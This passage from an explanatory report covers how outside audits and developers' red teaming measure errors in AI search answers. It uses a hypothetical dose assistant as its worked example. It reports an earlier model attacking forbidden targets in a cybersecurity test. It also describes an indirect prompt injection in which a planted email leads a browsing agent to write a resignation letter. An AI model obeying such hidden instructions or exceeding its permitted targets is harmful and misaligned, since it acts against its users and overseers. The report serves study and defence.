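| Liu and colleagues | Mixed, from old Google searches to exam essays | Sentence | Links do not fully support it | 48.5% |
| Tow Center | Unusual task, but easy for ordinary search | Answer | Wrong details about the article | Over 60% |
| EBU | Close to typical news questions | Answer | Journalist finds a significant issue | 45% |
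| NewsGuard, August 2025 | Adversarial, from known false claims | Answer | Repeats the claim | 35% |
| NPR, chatbots | Adversarial, from state propaganda | Answer | Does not fully debunk the story | About 25% |
| Webb | Selected as hard | Answer | Wrong answer | 9% |
| Webb | Selected as hard | Claim | Cited passages do not support it | 33% |
| Xu and colleagues | Typical of trending searches | Claim | Cited pages do not support it | 11% |
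| Agnoli and colleagues | Realistic, but long and mostly complex | Cited statement | Its linked pages do not support it | 43% |

The two rows for Oumi in this table describe the same answers, measured in different ways. An overview can give the right year for a museum's opening and still add two details that its sources don't contain. Sorting the table by the last column therefore doesn't show that Oumi tested the best system and the Tow Center the worst.

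Whether a study counts claims or whole answers matters just as much. Oumi found three times as high a share of unsupported claims as Xu and colleagues did. Yet the shares of fully supported answers were similar, with 39% of the answers in Oumi's test both correct and fully supported and 41.9% of the overviews in Xu and colleagues' study fully supported. The answers in Oumi's test had about three claims each, while the overviews had about 13 and so had many more chances to include an unsupported one. Oumi also compared claims with the passages that Google's links pointed to, while Xu and colleagues used whole pages.

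Two of the studies seem to contradict each other on the same product and subject. Xu and colleagues found support for 95% of claims about health, compared with 57% of cited statements in the HealthBench test. The 95% comes from only 74 overviews on trending health topics. HealthBench questions are longer and often describe a patient's situation, which may leave fewer pages that fit. Xu and colleagues also counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the overview supported it, while the HealthBench test required support from a page linked to that statement. The HealthBench figure leaves out factual statements with no link, which made up 20.8% of all statements. Counting those as failures, as Liu and colleagues would have, reduces the 57% to about 40%.

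### Google's objections

Google called Oumi's test flawed and said that SimpleQA doesn't reflect what people search for. It made a similar objection to NPR's questions, calling them rare. Google is right that neither test measures how often its users get a wrong answer, but it is less clear that the tests exaggerate the problem. SimpleQA's questions are hard, but each has a short answer that can be looked up, and questions of that kind had the highest citation recall in the 2023 study. Google could settle the matter by publishing the error rate for its own traffic and the rule used to grade the answers.

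The company also said that SimpleQA contains wrong answers, and that it prefers a corrected version with about a quarter of the questions. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two sets differ by no more than about three percentage points. That gap is small for a model that fails often, but it would be a third of the 9% error rate in Oumi's test, so the objection casts some doubt on the 91% figure. It doesn't affect the finding about unsupported claims, because Oumi didn't need an answer key for it.

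In reply to the 11% figure, Google told NPR that AI Overviews sometimes draw on several pages and run related searches in the background. Xu and colleagues had already compared each claim with every page they could retrieve from the overview's links. Information from a page that the overview doesn't cite may be correct, but the reader has no way to check it.

Google's other complaint about NPR's test was that many "failed" answers gave useful context and links. NPR defined failure strictly. Meta AI, for instance, repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France and added a caution in the sixth paragraph, but NPR did not count this as a debunk. NPR found that the summaries above search results seldom included such cautions, so a softer rule would probably have improved the chatbots' results more than Google's.

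Other companies didn't engage with the methods. OpenAI and Microsoft sent the Tow Center general statements that did not address its findings. Microsoft told NPR that its answers were grounded in search results, but grounding does not make an answer accurate when the results are false.

### What an auditor can't see

The same search can produce different AI Overviews seconds apart, and the Tow Center ran each excerpt only once per product. With 1,600 queries, this variation has little effect on the overall rate, but a single answer may not recur if the query is run again.

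Results also vary by day, and perhaps by place and account. On 2 April 2026, when the Artemis II mission launched, 32.1% of the searches in the study by Xu and colleagues produced an AI Overview, more than double the average. All their searches came from one region of the United States, through a fresh browser with no history. The carer might see different results on her phone, which has her location and past searches. Sadeghi and colleagues also found differences by language, with failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese, higher than in English.

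Companies can change a product at any time without telling auditors. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing summaries for them, and Google said some of its responses had also changed. Those changes may help the next person who asks the same thing, but they make the questions unreliable for a repeat test, which would show a large improvement even if the systems handled every other false story as badly as before.

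The biggest problem for outside auditors is that they don't know what people ask. Trending searches are real queries, but they favour news and events, and 51% of those in the 2026 study were about sport. A question about fever syrup that thousands of parents type every week may never trend. HealthBench covers plenty of medicine, but its typical question is 31 words long, unlike most real searches. Because outsiders don't know how often people ask each kind of question, they can't weight either result to get a rate for all of Google's users.

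### What outside rates add

Outside audits provide percentages, whereas the companies have mostly published descriptions. TechSpot reports an internal Google figure, a 28% hallucination rate for Gemini 3, but that rate is for the model working without Google Search, so it reveals little about AI Overviews, which depend on search.

Auditors can also measure what a company's chosen metric leaves out. Google's rate of one policy violation in 7 million queries didn't cover unsupported claims. Two teams with different questions and judges have since found that only about four in ten AI Overviews had support for all their claims. Some of this could be due to the missing social media pages in one study and the use of short passages in the other, but the finding doesn't depend on a single team's method.

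Auditors can put the same questions to several companies' products in the same week and make comparisons that no company's internal test provides. They can also let others check their work. Liu and colleagues released their raters' judgements, and both academic teams that measured AI Overviews in 2026 published their code and data, so critics who disagree with a definition can apply another to the same answers.

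Xu and colleagues report a separate rate of support for each of 19 subjects. A developer such as Google could measure its own answers by the same rule, weight each subject by its share of real traffic, which only it knows, and publish the overall rate without revealing anyone's searches.

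## How developers combine the two in release decisions

After the pharmacist reports the double dose, the developer has to turn her transcript into something it can measure, fix the cause and decide whether to release the assistant. At Microsoft, the transcript would go first to the measurement team that Ray described.

### From one transcript to a class of cases

The transcript covers only one syrup and one wording, so if the measurement team added just that conversation to its set, an engineer could make the assistant pass by blocking a single forum thread. The team first has to decide what the transcript is an example of. It might show that the assistant trusts forum posts about medicines, or that it takes numbers from pages about a different product, which could also happen with baby formula or engine oil. These readings lead to different tests and probably different fixes.

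Suppose the team chooses to test medicines that come in more than one strength. It writes 400 conversations about 40 of them, and the assistant gives a clearly wrong dose in 48 conversations, or 12%. The rate is high because the team chose medicines that are easy to confuse. An engineer then changes the assistant, the team runs the conversations again, and the pharmacist looks for failures in the new version.

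Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes a loop like this for Phi, a family of small language models. The Phi team trained candidate models on safety examples, measured them, gave the best ones to the red team, and wrote new safety examples based on the results. The red team concentrated on new abilities and on risks that existing automated measurements and public benchmarks could not cover. After several rounds, the Phi-3 models produced 75% less harmful content on average.

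Phi-4's developers added speech, so red teamers tested whether the model would guess personal characteristics from a speaker's voice. It did so on 27% of test prompts, and on 0.4% after the team added a standing instruction not to. However, anyone can download the model and leave the instruction out, and the rate would then probably be closer to 27%.

The Phi-3.5 models show why a team should probe again after a fix. Measurements in several languages showed that safety training had made the models refuse more harmful requests, but red teamers noticed that a model sometimes refused in English when the request was in another language. A refusal rate that counts refusals in any language would not reflect this.

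A later change can also undo a fix. According to Microsoft's *Making our generative AI products safer for consumers*, updates to a product's standing instructions go through rigorous testing. Engineers can guard against this problem with Microsoft's RAMPART tool, which runs tests automatically whenever the product changes. A test can run many times under a rule, such as requiring safe behaviour in at least 80% of runs, according to Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026).

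That rule would be far too lenient for medicine doses. With ten runs, an assistant would need eight safe answers to pass. The original assistant, which doubled the dose in about 30% of sessions, would have a 38% chance of passing without repair, and one that fails 10% of the time would pass about 93% of the time. If the team required 100 safe runs out of 100, it would catch both almost every time.

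### What a set of old failures leaves out

A measurement set built from past findings covers what testers happened to look for. If the pharmacists always asked for doses in millilitres, the set won't include a carer who measures with a kitchen teaspoon, however many conversations the team generates from their transcripts. The set grows with every finding, so it may look more complete than it is.

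Incident reports don't necessarily fill the gap. Microsoft says that every event in 2024 serious enough to class as an AI incident involved people deliberately misusing its products or trying to get round their security, rather than a malfunction or harmless use. That may mean serious malfunctions are rare, or that people rarely report errors such as a wrong dose in a polite answer. A company that based its tests on such incidents would mostly be testing for attacks.

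According to Dataconomy, OpenAI trained an automated attacker to probe Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. The attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports. In one demonstration, it planted an email with hidden instructions in a user's inbox. When the agent scanned the inbox to draft an out-of-office reply, it wrote a resignation message instead. After a security update, the agent recognised the attempt. This is evidence that the update works against that attack, but it doesn't show how often similar attacks would succeed.

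Testing a new version on old failures also makes it look better than it is. Suppose an assistant has a 5% chance of giving a wrong dose on each of 1,000 questions. One run will produce about 50 failures. If the team puts those 50 questions to the same assistant again, it will fail only two or three, so the failure rate on them falls from 100% to about 5% without any fix. The team can allow for this by rerunning the old version alongside the new one.

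To check whether engineers have fitted the fix too closely to the test, the team can reserve ten of its 40 medicines and show the engineers only the other 30. Rerunning the old version doesn't reveal this problem. The team should divide the set by medicine so that related conversations stay together.

| Medicines | Wrong doses before the fix | Wrong doses after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 30 the engineers worked with | 36 of 300 (12%) | 0 of 300 (0%) |
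| 10 the team reserved | 12 of 100 (12%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |

In this invented result, the engineers had blocked every misleading site they found in the first 300 conversations. The fix helps with other medicines too, but much less than the first row suggests. Someone who saw only the combined rate of 1.25% would miss the difference. If the engineers now study the five remaining failures and adjust the fix, the team will need new reserved medicines for its next test.

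### Whether to release the dose assistant

Suppose the engineers drop the list of blocked sites and instead have the assistant ask for the strength printed on the bottle and copy the dose from the matching leaflet. The team repeats its original test, and pharmacists find no wrong doses in the 1,000 conversations.

The decision then goes to a release reviewer. Microsoft says its product teams submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI cases for expert advice before release between July 2025 and June 2026. Employees answer a few factual questions about a product, and their answers determine which requirements it has to meet. A foreseeable risk of serious physical injury triggers an additional review, and a tool that tells carers how much medicine to give would seem to need one. Microsoft's central red team carried out just over 100 operations in 2025, so it probably can't examine most releases.

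The reviewer can conclude that the fix worked for the fever syrup, at least with carers like the simulated ones. The assistant had failed in nine of the 50 conversations about the syrup. If the failure rate were still 18%, the chance of no failures in 50 conversations would be about one in 20,000.

The reviewer can say much less about how small the remaining risk is. By the rule of three, 1,000 independent cases without an error put the overall error rate below about 0.3%, but only 50 of those cases involve the syrup, so the rate for the syrup could still be as high as about 6%. Even 0.3% might be unacceptable, because it would mean 3,000 wrong doses a year if carers asked a million such questions. The test can't rule out that many, though it gives no reason to expect them.

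It would therefore make sense to run more conversations about the medicines carers ask about most. The reviewer should also check how many carers now get no dose, because some may give up when the assistant asks about the bottle.

The pharmacist also needs to test again, this time targeting the fix. The new design depends on the carer knowing the syrup's strength, so she tells the assistant that the label has worn off. In two of ten sessions, the assistant uses an old leaflet from a pharmacy's website, written when the syrup was half as strong, and answers 10 ml.

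Both results can be correct, because none of the simulated carers had a worn label. The developer could make the assistant withhold the dose and send the carer to a pharmacist whenever the strength is unknown, so the reviewer doesn't have to hold back the whole assistant over this failure. The team would add worn labels to the measurement set and test the new rule on several hundred fresh conversations. A stricter reviewer might let the assistant show only the leaflet, since a wrong dose can do serious harm and a carer can read the leaflet herself.

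If the new tests go well, the reviewer could approve a release to a small share of users, with pharmacists checking a random sample of real dose answers every week. Those samples would give the developer its first direct estimate of how often carers get a wrong dose.

### Release documents for systems that search and browse

OpenAI publishes system cards that describe how it tested a model or product before release. Its *Deep Research System Card* (2025) covers a search agent that reads large amounts of online material over many steps. OpenAI used external red teaming and created a new test for prompt injection. It reports the number of samples and the attack success rate before and after it added safeguards.

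One safeguard stops deep research from opening or constructing arbitrary web addresses. Without it, an attacker could trick the model into leaking a secret key in an address. The safeguard works even after an injection succeeds, so it doesn't depend on the model resisting every attack. A developer can apply the same idea to doses by copying the figure from the leaflet instead of letting the model write it.

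OpenAI also had a fixed release rule. It could release a model only if, after safeguards, the model's risk was "medium" or below in four categories (weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, persuasion and model autonomy). OpenAI rated deep research "medium" in all four. The system card also covers hallucinations and prompt injection, but the rule set no maximum rate for them because they aren't among the four categories.

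VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan* reports that outside red teamers submitted 110 attacks on ChatGPT agent, which can operate a web browser, and that 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. The testing also exposed seven "universal exploits". The testers chose which attacks to submit, so the 15% that succeeded is not the agent's failure rate. OpenAI separately found that the agent resisted 95% of browser attacks in which a web page contains instructions unrelated to the user's task.

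OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has more detailed results. They include two internal tests in which an automated attacker called GPT-Red tries to make the model follow the wrong instructions, either directly as the user or by indirect prompt injection. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, ran a third test with 1,810 selected indirect attacks. These are the attack success rates for Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol:

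| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks, GPT-Red | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Indirect attacks, GPT-Red | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Indirect attacks, Gray Swan, at least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the same 3.77% for Sol, along with the 0.05% for direct attacks. Astra did better in every test, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is harder to judge. OpenAI also uses the GPT-Red approach in training, so Astra may have been trained against similar attacks.

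The number of attempts explains part of the gap between 0.21% and 8.5%. If every Gray Swan scenario were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, 8.5% over 15 attempts would mean about 0.6% per attempt. The rate per attempt would be higher if most of the successes came from a few scenarios. An attacker who can publish many web pages gets many attempts, so the rate over 15 attempts may be more useful for a search product. However, Gray Swan's scenarios cover coding, tool use and computer use rather than ordinary search.

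OpenAI has dropped an older injection test for search and function calling because recent models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them. A developer of a search product might still run it to check that an old weakness hasn't returned. OpenAI does this for jailbreaks, retesting Astra on those from earlier rounds and then attacking it again with its newest automated attackers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that automated red teaming had also helped the company extend GPT-5.6's safeguards to more universal jailbreaks.

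The fixed jailbreak test in the Astra card has the same weakness as a set of saved failures. OpenAI used prompts designed to defeat its earlier models and acknowledges that this made those models likely to score lower, so part of Astra's lead may come from the choice of prompts. To check whether Astra also resists unfamiliar attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used to generate training data, much as the dose team reserved ten medicines.

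To test for factual errors, OpenAI reruns conversations in which users reported a mistake by an earlier model. It checks whether Astra repeats that mistake and whether it makes any others. Both checks are useful because a model could learn the right dose for a syrup that a user asked about and still get other doses wrong. Astra did better than Sol on both measures. OpenAI warns that these conversations are especially prone to errors, so the error rates should be much higher than in ordinary use.

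In another test, closer to ordinary use, OpenAI simulated Astra's release on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI cautions that outside users may behave differently. A search company could similarly test a new version on a sample of past questions before release.

Some of Astra's results were zero, including one from a cybersecurity test in which Astra never attacked forbidden targets, while Sol did in 55.4% of runs. OpenAI says this result does not establish that Astra would respect every limit in real use.

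On 22 September, almost three weeks after publishing the card, the company also corrected it, revising Astra's scores on the health test HealthBench because of a misconfiguration. If the people who approved the release relied on the original scores, they used wrong figures.

Other documents give outsiders less to compare. In its 2025 documents on AI Mode, Google acknowledges the problems with framing and lost context described earlier, but the documents don't show how often either occurs. In a summary of its work on Browse with Copilot, a feature that carries out tasks on websites, Microsoft says it identified injection and privacy risks, red teamed realistic attacks, added safeguards and launched a preview.

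Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company plans to rely on automated red teaming and fast responses to new attacks. If OpenAI is right about prompt injection, developers will have to release these products with some risk of it and decide how much damage a successful attack could do.

### What laws and standards require

Regulation constrains how developers make release decisions. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, Bing and Google Search are very large online search engines, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Their providers must assess systemic risks, including harm to elections, public health and people's physical well-being, at least once a year and before introducing a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must also take steps to reduce the risks, which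 can include testing and adapting their algorithms, and must pay for independent audits.

The law sets no maximum failure rate for answers, but the European Commission's 2024 guidelines on elections make specific recommendations for generative AI. These include red teaming before release, a staged launch, and measuring how accurately a system answers questions about elections. A company that followed this advice would need both red teaming and measurement, at least for elections.

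In March 2024, the Commission asked Bing, Google Search and six other large services how they were managing the risks of generative AI. In May, it sent Bing the legally binding request described earlier. Such a request is not a finding that the company broke the law.

The EU's AI Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, and to conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025.

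The duty applies to the model, but many search failures, including the one with the forum thread, come from other parts of the product. The Digital Services Act covers the whole search service, so it suits these failures better, although a company might not treat a wrong dose for one syrup as a systemic risk.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has no power to stop a release, but its voluntary guidance influences how companies organise their testing. Microsoft follows NIST's framework, which divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. NIST's programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), announced in 2024, separates model testing, red teaming and field testing. In the syrup example, model testing could check whether the assistant reads a leaflet correctly, and the pharmacist would do the red teaming. In a field test, ordinary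 carers would use the assistant under realistic conditions, and researchers could see whether the carers notice a wrong dose or open the linked leaflet.
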